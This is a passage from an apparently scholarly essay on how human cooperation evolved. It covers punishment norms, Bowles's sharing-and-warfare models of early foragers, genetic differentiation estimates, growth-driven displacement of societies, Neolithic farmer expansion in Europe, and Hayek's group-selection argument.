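The second version predicts that people will punish rule-breakers simply because they broke a rule. Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, found that in every test where this theory and one based on personal gain made different predictions, people behaved as the personal-gain theory predicted. However, Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that people punished defectors more when their group was competing with another, as cultural group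 selection would suggest. Competition didn't make them punish cooperators more.

*Cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Baum and Richerson, 2025) tested whether a custom of punishing can be passed on. Students in groups of ten played a game in which they could contribute to a common pot, write messages and punish each other. Punishment worked better when more players joined in. The groups were arranged in chains, and each group left written advice for the next or, in a second experiment, some of its members stayed on. Later groups became better at coordinating their punishment of defectors, which supports the idea that punishing can become a group custom. But the chains ran separately and no group could displace another, so the experiments did not test competition between groups.

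Smith's other objection is that a process that takes 500 years is too slow to explain how cooperation varies. Food sharing differs among groups of the same people, often according to local conditions, and cooperative behaviour can change within a generation. Smith grants that imitation and migration work faster, but doubts that they explain such short-term changes. He also cites a survey of 60 cultures that found similar moral rules everywhere, such as helping relatives, returning favours and being brave. If punishment could hold any norm in place, one might expect more variety. Smith admits that groups with worse norms may already have disappeared, so the survey is weak evidence either way.

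### Rules that people design for themselves

The village of Alanya in Turkey had been overfishing for years when its fishermen began looking for a solution in the 1970s. After about ten years of trial and error, they had a system in which they drew lots for fishing spots, regularly moved between them, and could easily catch anyone who cheated. Nobody conquered Alanya, and Smith says it didn't copy a more successful neighbour either.

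Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, think that much human cooperation began this way. In their account, people can tell roughly which rules would benefit them, and they try to make others follow those rules. The results depend on who has the power to enforce what:

- If power is fairly equal, people agree on rules that benefit most of them. In the California Gold Rush, miners had no working courts to turn to, so they passed rules on property and safety by majority vote and punished offenders together.
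- If power is unequal, the rules favour the powerful. On merchant ships, where captains could lawfully use force, the rules served the captains. On pirate ships, whose crews shared ownership, they were much more democratic.

Existing models of cultural group selection do not easily explain the contrast between the two kinds of ship, because they generally assume that all punishers lose the same amount by punishing and that people punish whether or not a rule benefits them.

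Handley and Mathew replied with their Kenyan evidence. In one Turkana area, raiding causes about half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders try to negotiate peace. If people simply designed rules in their own interest, they ought to ban raids on other peoples. Instead, their norms encourage such raids, while deterring raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana. This argument is good but not decisive, because one people can't make peace alone, and each group may do best by raiding if it expects its neighbours to raid. The Rendille, who had the most to lose from a war with the Samburu, did keep the peace with them.

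The two theories also answer somewhat different questions. Singh and colleagues accept that cultural group selection happens, and think that self-interest often produces the rules that competition between groups then spreads. Self-interest can also stop good rules from spreading. Tsar Nicholas I opposed railways and factories in Russia, possibly because he feared that they would bring peasants together in cities, where the peasants could organise against him. Rulers may also copy harmful rules that suit them. After Reconstruction, legislatures in the American South borrowed segregation laws from one another, although the laws served white voters at the expense of everyone else. A society's success makes its rules attractive to a neighbouring society only if the people who can change the neighbour's rules expect to benefit too.

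## Sharing as a tax in Bowles's models of early human groups

When the Ache of eastern Paraguay go foraging, about three-quarters of the food anyone brings in goes to people outside that person's immediate family. Bowles has asked whether competition between bands could have spread band-wide sharing rules like this, together with a genetic disposition to altruism. He suggests that sharing works as a tax that offsets part of what altruists lose by helping.

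Sharing food is a form of reproductive leveling, meaning any practice that reduces differences in how many children members of a group raise. Monogamy is another, because it stops a successful man from taking several wives. In a commentary, Robert Boyd wrote that such practices "act like redistributive taxes" (quoted by the blogger Molly, 2006).

### How a flat tax protects altruists

Suppose every member of a group puts a fraction *t* of their payoff into a common pot, and the group divides the pot equally. In a group with an average payoff of *π̄*, someone who earned *π* ends up with

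(1 − *t*)*π* + *tπ̄*

Every member receives the same *tπ̄*, so it cancels out when we compare two members. An altruist who was *c* behind the others before sharing is (1 − *t*)*c* behind afterwards. Sharing doesn't change the group's average payoff, because it only redistributes payoffs among members.

In Wilson's undivided group of 100, half of them altruists, the average altruist had 11.47 offspring and the average selfish member had 12.53. If the group pools two-thirds of all payoffs, the averages become 11.82 and 12.18. After one generation, the altruists' share falls to 49.3% instead of 47.8%.

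Unless *t* is 1, altruists still lose ground in every mixed group, so sharing can't spread altruism by itself. But with sharing, altruists need less help from competition between groups. In very large groups with Wilson's payoffs, altruism spreads only if F_ST is above 0.20 without sharing, or above about 0.08 with two-thirds sharing.

### A simulation with lethal conflict

Bowles and colleagues simulated 20 groups of about 20 people. At the start there were no altruists and no sharing. Each generation went like this:

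1. Members of a group met in pairs and played the cooperation game, with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1. They also had 10 units from other sources, so a selfish member had about 10% more offspring than an altruist in the same group.
2. People reproduced in proportion to their payoffs. One child in a thousand had its type redrawn at random.
3. One person in five moved to another group.
4. Each group had a one-in-four chance of entering a conflict. The group with the higher total payoff won, and everyone in the losing group died. The winners' offspring filled both sites, and the enlarged group split at random into two.

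Two customs could evolve, the sharing rate *t* and segmentation *s*. Segmentation is the fraction of meetings that people have with their own type, which might rise if like-minded people camp near one another. Together the two customs reduce the altruists' disadvantage within a group from *c* to (1 − *t*)(*c* − *sb*). Bowles and colleagues capped *s* at 1/2, where the disadvantage disappears, so altruists could never do better than selfish members of their own group.

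Daughter groups inherited both customs from their parent group, and the level of each rose or fell slightly by chance. The customs also lowered the average payoff by ½(*s*² + *t*²). For sharing, this loss represents the weaker incentive to work, since a forager in a band of 20 that pools two-thirds of its food keeps only about 37% of any extra food she finds. The formula is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much a band loses by sharing.

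| | Neither custom | Both customs |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of altruists | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Altruists' disadvantage within groups | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Group size up to which most people were altruists | 8 | about 22 |
| Migration per generation up to which most people were altruists | 13% | 21% |

The customs also made altruism possible with less war. When the chance of conflict was 0.3 per generation, altruists averaged less than 20% of the population without the customs and more than 80% with them.

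Segmentation reduced the altruists' disadvantage more than sharing did. The disadvantage fell from 0.102 to 0.063 when only segmentation could evolve, and to 0.080 when only sharing could. The increase from 0.06 to 0.52 therefore came from a modest tax combined with a strong tendency for altruists to meet each other.

Altruism could also take 17,000 to 26,000 generations to spread widely when the mutation rate was one in 100,000. At 25 years per generation, that is more than 400,000 years, longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed. But the model had only 20 groups, and the wait would be much shorter with hundreds or thousands, because altruists have to become common by chance in only one of them.

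### Why sharing declined once altruists were common

Sharing rates did not keep rising along with altruism. When altruists became very common, groups that shared a lot tended to lose conflicts to groups that shared less.

Suppose two groups have the same mixture of altruists and selfish members, but one pools 10% of payoffs. Pooling lowers its members' average payoff by 0.005, so at first it would lose a conflict with the other group. But the sharing group loses its altruists more slowly, and each altruist adds to the group's total payoff. If half the members are altruists, this makes up for the loss after about two generations, leaving migration aside. If 90% are, it takes about six, because altruists decline slowly when there are few selfish members to outcompete them. Conflicts came every four generations on average, so the sharing group would typically be ahead by the next conflict at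 50% altruists but not at 90%.

In one run, altruists were very common around the 550th generation, and then both customs declined. Altruism usually crashed soon after such declines and recovered only after the customs had risen again by chance. Long periods of peace also caused crashes. When Bowles and colleagues kept the population free of altruists, neither custom spread.

In this model, competition between groups favours a tax only if a group has both altruists to protect and enough selfish members to threaten them. Sharing also has uses that the model leaves out, such as feeding a hunter through an unlucky week, which remain even when everyone cooperates.

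### The condition for altruism to spread

In 2006, Bowles replaced the simulation with a formula he could fill in with measurements. It starts from the Price equation's condition that, for altruism to spread, F_ST/(1 − F_ST) must be greater than *L*/*G*, the altruist's loss within its group divided by the group's gain from altruism.

1. In each generation, a group faces a decisive contest with probability *κ*. If it survives, it takes over a site that another group has lost, doubles in size and splits in two. If it doesn't, it disappears.
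2. Let *v* be how much likelier a group of altruists is to survive than a group without any. Surviving means a size of 2 and failing means a size of 0, so *G* = 2*κv*.
3. An altruist loses (1 − *t*)*c* after sharing. It gets back *b*/*n* on average, because its help goes to a random one of the *n* group members and may come back to itself. It also gets back 2*κv*/*n*, because one more altruist makes the whole group a little likelier to survive.
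4. Dividing *L* by *G* gives the condition

F_ST/(1 − F_ST) > [(1 − *t*)*c* − *b*/*n*]/(2*κv*) − 1/*n*

For a typical case, take F_ST = 0.076, *n* = 32, *b* = *c* = 0.05 and *κ* = 1/7. Altruists then give up 5% of the offspring they would otherwise have. Their help is worth no more than it costs, so they benefit their group only in contests. The left side is 0.076/0.924, or 0.082. The right side depends on how much people share and how much altruists help their group survive:

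| Sharing rate | Altruists survive 3 contests in 4, selfish groups 1 in 4 (*v* = 1/2) | Altruists always survive, selfish groups never (*v* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| One-third | 0.19 | 0.080 |
| Two-thirds | 0.074 | 0.022 |

Altruism spreads where the figure is below 0.082. With the more cautious value of *v*, it spreads with two-thirds sharing but not without sharing. Sharing also triples the largest reproductive loss at which altruism can spread, from about 1.8% of a person's offspring to about 5.3%. But the margin is thin, because this altruism would decline if people pooled less than about 64%.

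### Where the numbers come from

Bowles collected 13 estimates of F_ST, a measure of genetic differences between groups, from foraging peoples. They range from 0.007 among camps of the !Kung in southern Africa to 0.170 among native Siberian populations, with a median of 0.076. He thought that early human groups probably differed more, because of the population crashes of the late Pleistocene.

The median band in a survey of 235 hunter-gatherer peoples had 19 members. Bowles assumed that five bands would fight together and that a third of their members would be of breeding age, which gives a group size of 32.

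Across the groups with usable data, foragers shared about 76% of their food. Bowles lowered this estimate to two-thirds because researchers may be more likely to record sharing where people do a lot of it.

Five foraging peoples gained or lost an average of 16% of their territory per generation. Bowles calculated that if every group won or lost about this much land in every generation, the effect on group size would match that of a fight to the death every 6.7 generations, which he rounded to seven. Including deaths in battle would have shortened the interval to 4.7 generations.

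**Survival.** Bowles wrote that nobody can estimate *v* from evidence, so he tried two values.

Bowles applies the same two-thirds sharing rate to every cost of altruism. A band can share meat, but it can't restore the life of a man who dies defending it, though it may feed his children. Risking death in battle is the kind of altruism most likely to win territory, and the tax probably protects people who do it much less than the food records suggest.

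### If groups compete without conquest

In his supplement, Bowles also considers the case where there is land to spare and cooperative groups simply raise more children, who move elsewhere. Altruism without sharing then spreads only if F_ST is greater than *c*/*b*, the same condition as for Wilson's payoffs in very large groups. At the median F_ST of 0.076, the benefit must be 13 times the cost. It must be more than ten times the cost in 10 of the 13 forager samples, and over 140 times the cost among the !Kung.

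Two-thirds sharing would lower the benefit, *b*, required at the median from 13 times the altruist's loss to about five times. Ordinary help would probably still fall short of this, but a warning call or food given to a starving person might be enough. With conquest, the size of *b* hardly matters, because altruists make up for their losses by helping their group win land. Bowles's results for early humans therefore depend on groups having often taken territory from one another.

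### How different neighbouring groups were

Langergraber, Schubert and colleagues (2011), in *Genetic differentiation and the evolution of cooperation in chimpanzees and humans*, questioned Bowles's F_ST values. Bowles had converted three of them, including the highest, from estimates based on DNA that people inherit only from their mother or only from their father. Such estimates can be misleading if mostly women or mostly men move between groups. Many of the populations he compared also lived too far apart to have fought each other.

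They therefore used DNA inherited from both parents and compared only peoples who lived within 500 kilometres of each other. They also analysed 486 chimpanzees from 18 groups, since chimpanzees also kill members of neighbouring groups.

| Pairs of groups | Average F_ST | Pairs at or above 0.076 |
|---|---|---|
| Foragers (253 pairs) | 0.005 | 1 |
| Foragers with unrelated languages (14 pairs) | 0.013 | 0 |
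| Farmers and herders (539 pairs) | 0.015 | 1 |
| Chimpanzees (25 pairs) | 0.014 | 0 |

If F_ST was between 0.005 and 0.013, altruism with the costs in the worked example would have needed sharing rates of about 84 to 87% to spread, which is higher than the Ache average. At two-thirds sharing, altruism could have spread only if it cost at most about 2% of a person's offspring.

The two sets of estimates differ partly because of how they were measured. F_ST can't get very high for DNA markers with many variants, such as those Langergraber and colleagues used, so a gene with only two variants might have a higher F_ST between the same groups. They preferred another measure for this reason, but it also showed no greater differences among humans than among chimpanzees. They accept that today's peoples may be a poor guide to the Pleistocene, and that one unusually isolated population could have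 been enough. Bowles had made a similar point in 2006, writing that altruism might have started to spread from just a few of a vast number of groups.

Chimpanzees are the bigger problem for Bowles, because if their groups differ as much as ours and fight as lethally, war between genetically different groups can't explain why humans cooperate so much more. Sharing could explain part of the difference. *Rapid evolution of cooperation in group-living animals* offers another possibility, that cooperation does better the more common it already is, so two species with similar groups could settle at very different levels of cooperation. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions two explanations for human cooperation that don't require war: people raise children together, and they depend on one another to find food.

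### How often early foragers fought

In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles (2009) estimated the share of deaths due to war in 23 foraging populations, using skeletons for 15 and ethnographers' reports for the other eight. Both sets averaged 14%, but populations varied widely. War killed 46% of the people buried in one ancient Nubian cemetery, 3% at a nearby site, and nobody at Gobero in Niger. Bowles left sharing out of this model and concluded that war was deadly enough for quite costly altruism to spread even without it.

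Fry and Söderberg (2013), in *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, think that such figures exaggerate war. They examined all 148 killings recorded in the earliest good ethnographies of 21 nomadic foraging societies from a standard sample.

- In 55% of the cases with clear information, one person killed one other person.
- In 85%, killer and victim belonged to the same society.
- Ten of the 21 societies had no killing by more than one person.
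- Disputes between groups caused 50 of the killings, but 38 of those were among the Tiwi of northern Australia.
- Only two killings were over borders or resources.

They argue that nomads have little reason to go to war. Bands keep exchanging members, so people have relatives on the other side. Nobody can order anyone to fight, there is little to steal, and people who quarrel can walk away.

In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg "Lethal aggression in mobile forager bands"* (2013), Bowles replied that his model depends on the share of all deaths that result from conflict between groups, whereas Fry and Soderberg had measured the share of killings. If a third of adults died violently and a third of those killings were between groups, war would cause 11% of all deaths, even though most killings would be personal. The killers' motives don't matter to the model, because two men who kill a member of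 another band over a woman still weaken that band.

He also thought their sample was biased towards peace. It left out settled foragers, who lived in rich coastal and river areas and often fought. All 21 societies lived under states that tried to stop them fighting, and in a far more stable climate than the Pleistocene's. Two of his own estimates included deaths in conflicts with people who weren't foragers, as Fry and Söderberg had complained. Leaving them out lowers the overall average only from 14% to 13%.

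Bowles is right that counts of killings can't test his model without counts of all deaths. But his 2006 result depends more on land than on deaths, because his estimate of one decisive contest every seven generations comes only from changes in territory in five societies. If half as many groups won or lost land in each generation, decisive contests would come every 14 generations, and people would have to share about 81% for the altruism in the worked example to spread. Fry and Söderberg's finding that nomads almost never killed over borders or resources bears directly on how often these contests occurred, although a band that flees after a revenge killing also loses its land.

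Later work hasn't settled the matter. The surveys cited in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* find that nomadic foragers go to war, but how often and how severely varies widely from place to place. Skeletons are hard to interpret because they rarely show who the killer was. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* describes 10,000 years of frequent violence among foragers in northern Chile, but chemical traces in the sampled bones suggest that the fights were mostly among locals. A high rate of violent death therefore doesn't by itself show that groups were conquering one another.

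### Whether sharing or altruism came first

Sharing could keep altruism going in a population that already has both, but it may not explain how either began. Boyd, quoted in Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*, thought it fair to use leveling to explain why altruism is stable, but wrote that whether it is "sufficient to explain its origin is not yet clear". Langergraber and colleagues report that some critics go further and say leveling may itself depend on altruism, because someone has to insist that a good hunter hand over his meat, and everyone else benefits when they do.

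The simulation by Bowles and colleagues gives a partial answer, because both sharing and altruism began at zero and rose together. A little sharing puts a group at almost no disadvantage, so it can appear by chance and then spread if it happens to protect a few altruists. But everyone in the simulation follows their group's sharing rule. Bowles and colleagues justify this by saying that people who refuse to share may be ostracized, so sharing is in their own interest once the others do it. That explains how a sharing rule lasts, but not who shunned the first people to break it.

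But sharing might not have needed altruists. A hunter who kills a large animal can't eat it all before it spoils, so he loses little by giving most of it away, and he may get meat from others when his own luck is bad. Direct reciprocity would be enough to start such a custom. Boyd suggests a similar order of events, in which language or culture first produced leveling, which then reduced altruists' disadvantage enough for genes that favour altruism to spread.

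If so, the number of children people raise should vary less within human groups than within chimpanzee groups, for reasons that don't depend on altruism. Langergraber and colleagues thought this possible but couldn't check it, because chimpanzees live so long and breed so slowly that nobody had yet followed enough of them for a whole lifetime.

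## When a faster-growing society displaces others

In Bowles's model of early humans, a group spreads by winning conflicts and taking land. A society might also displace its neighbours peacefully, by growing faster. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought that private property and trade spread largely in this way. Whether faster growth leads to displacement depends on what is growing, how long the lead lasts, and what the neighbours do.

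### Four kinds of growth

A society can grow in population, output, land, or number of imitators, and these don't always grow together. Suppose two countries start with equal populations and equal output. In one, the population stays constant and income per person rises by 3% a year. In the other, the population grows by 2% a year and income per person by 1%. Both economies grow by about 3% a year, so each country keeps about half of the total output. After a century, though, the first country has only 12% of the people. The example is realistic in that rich societies today often have low birth rates.

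The spread of a rule is measured by how many people live under it. A society's output matters only if it helps the society raise more children, take more land, attract migrants or impress its neighbours.

A society's share of the world's output can grow quickly while its share of the world's people shrinks. China produced about 12% of the world's output in 2013. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, the economists Pritchett and Summers (2014) calculated that it would produce 37.5% by 2033 if its output per person kept growing at the 9.7% a year of the previous decade. The United Nations projections they used had China's population hardly growing, so its share of the world's people would shrink over the same period.

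### The arithmetic of a constant lead

Let *x* be the faster society's share of the total, and *g* the gap between its growth rate and everyone else's. The odds that a random person (or dollar, or hectare) belongs to the faster society are *x*/(1 − *x*). If the gap stays constant, the odds grow exponentially:

*x*/(1 − *x*) = *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀) × *e*^(*gt*)

where *x*₀ is the starting share and *t* the number of years. A society that goes from 1% to 50% of the total raises its odds from 1/99 to 1, so *gt* has to reach the natural logarithm of 99, which is about 4.6.

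| Gap in growth rates | Years from 1% to 10% | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 1,200 | 2,300 | 4,600 |
| 1 point | 240 | 460 | 920 |
| 2 points | 120 | 230 | 460 |

Small gaps in growth rates can have large effects if they last. Japan went from economic backwater to superpower with an average growth lead over the United States of only 0.8 percentage points a year (Pritchett 2000). A lead of that size doubles a country's relative position in about 87 years.

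For a faster-growing society to displace others, five things have to be true:

1. The gap lasts for centuries.
2. Its cause is something the society passes on, such as a rule, rather than good luck.
3. Other societies don't copy that cause.
4. The society has room to keep growing.
5. Its larger share comes at the expense of the others, so that they shrink or disappear.

The last two conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose one population grows by 2% a year and the other by 1%. When the faster one reaches half of the total after 460 years, it is nearly 10,000 times its original size, which few places on Earth could support. The slower one has meanwhile grown 99-fold, so it has lost share but has not been displaced.

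A faster-growing society displaces others only when something is scarce, usually land. Many models of group selection assume this scarcity. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, for instance, a group dies whenever another one splits. In studies of real societies, researchers have to show that the scarcity exists.

### Leads in growth seldom last

In *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, Easterly, Kremer and colleagues (1993) compared the growth of output per worker in 115 countries in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. The correlation between growth in one decade and the next was only 0.1 to 0.3, so growth in the previous decade explained less than 10% of the variation. In data for 23 countries going back to 1870, the correlation between one 30-year period and the next was still only about 0.1. Portugal's output per worker grew reasonably well from 1870 to 1899, fell over the next 30 years, grew at an average rate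 over the 30 after that, and then grew at one of the fastest rates from 1960 to 1988.

Pritchett and Summers repeated the exercise with more recent data and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.36 between growth rates in neighbouring decades. They also examined the 28 episodes in which a country's income per person grew by more than 6% a year. The median episode lasted nine years, only one year longer than the minimum their method allowed. Of the 21 that had ended, 19 ended in slower growth, and the median rate afterwards was 2.1%, close to the world average.

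Growth leads usually shrink quickly, so calculations that assume a constant lead overstate how much a society gains. In Pritchett and Summers's regressions, roughly 0.3 of a country's lead over average growth survives into the next decade. A society growing 2 percentage points faster than average now would be 0.6 points ahead in the next decade, 0.18 in the one after, and so on. Together, these leads would multiply the ratio of its share to everyone else's by only 1.33. A society that started with 1% of the total would end up with 1.3%, whereas with a constant 2-point lead it would reach half in 230 years. Pritchett and Summers found that fast growth persists somewhat better than slow growth, with a coefficient of 0.44, but that would still raise the society's share to only 1.4%.

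These fluctuations could still hide a small permanent advantage. Suppose a rule permanently adds 0.2 points to a society's annual growth rate, while luck raises or lowers that rate by about 2 points in each decade, which is roughly how much countries differ. After four centuries, the rule has multiplied the society's odds by 2.2, while luck has typically multiplied or divided them by about 3.5. The society with the better rule would win more often than not, but it would be hard to distinguish the rule's effect from luck in a single pair of societies.

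China is the most impressive exception to the pattern, but its lead has shrunk. The economist Branko Milanovic reports in *How severe is China's growth slowdown (in historical perspective)?* that its growth per person fell from about 10% a year to 7% and then to just under 5%, in steps of a decade. Pritchett and Summers's regressions predicted an average of 5.0% for 2013 to 2023 and 3.3% for the following decade, so China has slowed less than they expected.

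Milanovic also compared China with 187 countries since 1950. A typical country at China's current income grows by about 2% a year. If China's growth keeps slowing along its current path, it will reach the typical rate when its income is about 50% higher than now. Japan, too, grew much faster than other countries at its income level, then fell back to the average.

### Rules that raise income once

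A society that grows fast because its exports rise in price can't pass that advantage on to its daughter societies. Easterly and colleagues found that the features economists usually credit for growth, such as education and political stability, are very persistent, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 across decades, so they can't explain why the same country grows fast in one decade and slowly in the next. Shocks are part of the reason, especially changes in the prices of a country's exports and imports. Shocks accounted for less of the difference in growth between countries than policies did in the 1970s, but for more in the 1980s. In the 1980s, an improvement in these prices worth 1% of output a year raised annual growth by 0.85 points.

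Alternatively, they suggested, technology developed around the world may set the long-run growth rate for every country, and national characteristics may determine only how rich each country is compared with the others. Relative incomes are very stable. Among 28 countries with data, the correlation between income rankings in 1870 and 1988 was 0.82.

In *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited*, Pesaran and Smith (2026) model some characteristics as shifting a country's income up or down once, and others as keeping its growth rate higher by affecting how much it benefits from new technology. In their data, countries that protected property from expropriation had higher long-run levels of output per person.

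Displacement takes centuries, so a lasting gain in growth rate contributes much more to it than a one-time gain in wealth. Suppose a society adopts a rule that makes it 50% richer over 30 years. During that time it grows about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than other societies, which could be mistaken for the start of displacement. But the lead ends once the rule has had its full effect, and a society that started with 1% of world output then has 1.5%.

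Easterly and colleagues found that growth in the number of workers persisted much more than growth in output per worker, so it is more likely to give a society a lasting lead. A society that displaces others is therefore more likely to do it by having more children than by getting richer faster, and today's rich societies tend to have fewer children than poorer ones.

### Catching up and copying

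Poor countries seem to catch up with rich ones slowly, even though they can adopt machines and methods that rich ones have already paid to develop. Pesaran and Smith studied 157 countries between 1950 and 2019. Standard regressions of growth on starting income suggest that countries close only 0.3 to 0.6% of the gap each year. At that rate, closing half of a gap takes about 115 to 230 years.

Pesaran and Smith think these regressions are badly biased, because lasting differences between countries make the estimated speed too low. Using a method that allows for such differences, they found that countries close 11% of the gap to their own long-run paths each year. A poor country can therefore recover quickly from a recession without catching up with rich ones.

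*Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century* (2024) reports a more hopeful pattern in recent years. Richer countries grew faster than poorer ones between 1980 and 2000, but poorer countries have grown faster since. Pesaran and Smith dispute earlier research that reached a similar conclusion. Two decades are too short to settle the matter, and a poor country may catch up for reasons unrelated to copying a rich one's laws.

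Copying has opposite effects on a society and on its rules. It ends the society's lead but spreads the rule faster. Suppose 1% of people live under a new rule, and that those who follow it increase by *g* more per year than those who don't. Outsiders also convert, at a yearly rate of *f* multiplied by the followers' share of the population. The odds of following the rule then grow at a rate of *g* + *f*. Once everyone follows the rule, the share of people who descend from the society that started it is 0.01^(*f*/(*g* + *f*)). With a growth lead of one point:

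| Conversion rate, *f* | Years for the rule to go from 1% to 50% | Final share of people descended from the original society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 460 | 100% |
| 0.1% a year | 420 | 66% |
| 1% a year | 230 | 10% |
| 3% a year | 115 | 3% |

If everyone mixes with everyone else, and converts multiply as fast as people born to the rule, even a little copying leaves many descendants of the other societies in place. A rule can therefore take over the whole population while the people who invented it remain a small minority. This also lets researchers use genes to learn how a custom spread.

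### Farmers and foragers in Europe

Farming reached Europe from Anatolia about 8,500 years ago and moved across the continent at roughly 1 kilometre a year. Archaeologists long disagreed about whether foragers learned to farm or farmers moved in and displaced them. Ancient DNA now favours the second explanation. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) estimates that few foragers learned to farm.

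LaPolice and colleagues simulated individuals who moved around a map of Europe, had children, competed for land and died. Foragers could become farmers, with a probability that depended on a learning rate and on the share of farmers around them. The researchers ran the simulation with different learning rates and compared the results with the ancestry of 618 people who lived in Europe during or after the arrival of farming.

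The simulations best matched the DNA data with a learning rate of about 0.1% a year, meaning that only one farmer in a thousand at the edge of the expansion converted a forager to farming each year. With a rate above 0.3%, farmers' descendants would have made up less than half of the population in most of the simulated area, far below the share found in the DNA data. Farmers and foragers also rarely had children together. If foragers never learned to farm from their neighbours, over 98% of matings must have been within each group to fit the data.

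No one could have inferred any of this from the speed of the expansion, because learning at 0.1% a year made farming spread only about 0.5% faster. Even much more learning would have barely changed the speed.

The spread of farming is probably the clearest case of a faster-growing society replacing others. Farming fed many more people per square kilometre, so farmers could keep multiplying on land where foragers had reached their limit. Farmers taught it to their children, and few foragers took it up. LaPolice and colleagues modelled this spread, but they took the growth rates and population densities of both groups from earlier research, so their results do not show how large the farmers' advantage was. In their simplest model, for example, foragers started at one-twentieth of the farmers' density.

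Farmers spread more slowly than the 460-year calculation implies, because it assumes that the two societies mix. In fact, most farmers lived far behind the frontier, on land that was already full. In the simplest models, the frontier moves at 2√(*aD*), where *a* is the growth rate on empty land and *D* measures how far people move, so doubling the growth rate makes the frontier only 41% faster. At 1 kilometre a year, farmers needed 3,000 years to cover 3,000 kilometres.

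In some places, farmers did not take over. In *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 112 people who lived between 8500 and 1700 BC in the wetlands and river valleys of what are now the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany. In most of Europe, incoming farmers had replaced 70 to 100% of local ancestry. In this area, people with about half their ancestry from foragers persisted some 3,000 years longer than in most other regions.

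Local communities seem to have taken in farmer women and learned some farming from them, while continuing to live mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering. Y chromosomes pass from father to son, and all 43 of the early and middle Neolithic men carried types common among foragers, but 50 of the 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. The land didn't suit the farmers' methods, so farming gave them much less of an advantage there.

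The descendants of the farmers who had replaced the foragers were later replaced themselves. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* describes a tomb at Bury in northern France, where people from southern France and Iberia had replaced the tomb's builders by about 2900 BC. This was around the time of the "Neolithic decline", a fall in population in much of northern Europe. In Britain, according to Olalde and colleagues, people who used Bell Beaker pottery replaced 90 to 100% of the local farmers' ancestry after about 2500 BC. The newcomers and the people they replaced were all farmers, so farming can't have been what gave the newcomers their advantage.

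### Hayek's argument

Hayek developed his theory most fully in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). The legal scholar Todd Zywicki summarises and defends it in *Was Hayek Right About Group Selection After All?* (2000), a review of Sober and Wilson's *Unto Others*.

Hayek observed that no single person knows enough to run an economy. If many people own property, make contracts and trade, each can act on what they know, so the society produces more and can feed more people. A larger population allows people to specialise more, which makes the society richer still. "We can be few and savage, or many and civilised", he wrote. Groups with rules of property, contract and trade would therefore outgrow the others. Hayek thought it mattered little whether they then won by force, by attracting migrants or by example, because a larger and richer society had the advantage in each case.

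He also thought that groups that happened to follow the rules multiplied, and that people didn't need to understand why the rules worked. He didn't think his theory depended on whether group selection occurs in biology.

In 1986, the economist Viktor Vanberg objected that Hayek's theory had the same problem as early group selection theories. If a rule requires people to make sacrifices for their group, members who ignore it do better than those who obey it. A theory about why groups with the rule succeed doesn't explain why individuals keep following it.

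Zywicki answers that if the objection were right, companies couldn't exist. Employees who shirk benefit from their colleagues' work, yet companies survive because supervisors watch for shirkers. A society can similarly punish people who break its norms, and it can keep the burden of enforcement low by giving the job to a church or a court.

This is a good answer to Vanberg, and the models of Boyd and colleagues, in which punishers lose almost nothing once defectors are rare, make it stronger. But it creates a difficulty for Hayek, because punishment can sustain harmful rules as well as useful ones. That a society enforces private property therefore doesn't show that private property is good for it. Competition between societies has to select the useful rules, and it can do so through growth only if faster-growing societies keep their lead and rivals don't copy them.

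Some of Hayek's rules may not need this defence. Once most people around a trader keep their contracts and refuse to deal with cheats, the trader benefits directly from being honest. Vanberg accepted that self-interest can explain rules of this kind. His objection applies to rules that require individuals to give something up permanently, and it isn't obvious how many of the rules Hayek admired do that.

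The economist Geoffrey Hodgson made a different criticism in 1991. He accepted that selection can act on groups but pointed out that it can also act on whole economic systems, and that the theory doesn't imply that markets with little government will win. He expected a mixed economy instead. Zywicki replied that mixed economies reward free riders, because people can use politics to take wealth that others have created, and he doubted that such a society could compete. His claim depends on how much redistribution costs, and estimating that takes evidence on taxes and growth, not group selection theory.

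The link between wealth and population is a bigger weakness in Hayek's theory. According to Zywicki, Hayek considered population growth the key to success in competition between groups. Most of history supports his account of how trade and property allowed populations to grow. But societies that have become rich under these rules now often have few children. If their rules still spread, it must be because others copy them or move to places that have them. Hayek's theory allows for this, but then the rules no longer spread because capitalist societies grow faster.

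### When all groups share one resource

A growing society can use up the resources it depends on, although Hayek assumed that growth is good for the society that achieves it. In *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026) simulated societies competing for a renewable resource, such as a forest or a fish stock.

Their model starts with 500 agents in ten clusters on a grid of 41 by 41 patches. Each agent needs food to stay alive and grow, and larger agents need more. When it has enough food, and an empty patch is available, it reproduces. An agent also has a 10% chance of copying a larger neighbour's traits, which are:

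- **Harvesting.** Restrained agents never take more than the resource can replace. Unrestrained agents take as much as they physically can.
- **Defending territory.** An agent attacks no one, everyone, or only neighbours who don't carry its group's marker, which is a colour.
- **Sharing.** An agent lets everyone, no one, or only its own group harvest its patch.
- **Monitoring.** Some agents check how much others harvest, and can exclude those who take too much.

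The rules about territory, sharing and monitoring come from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that had managed fisheries, forests and pastures successfully for a long time.

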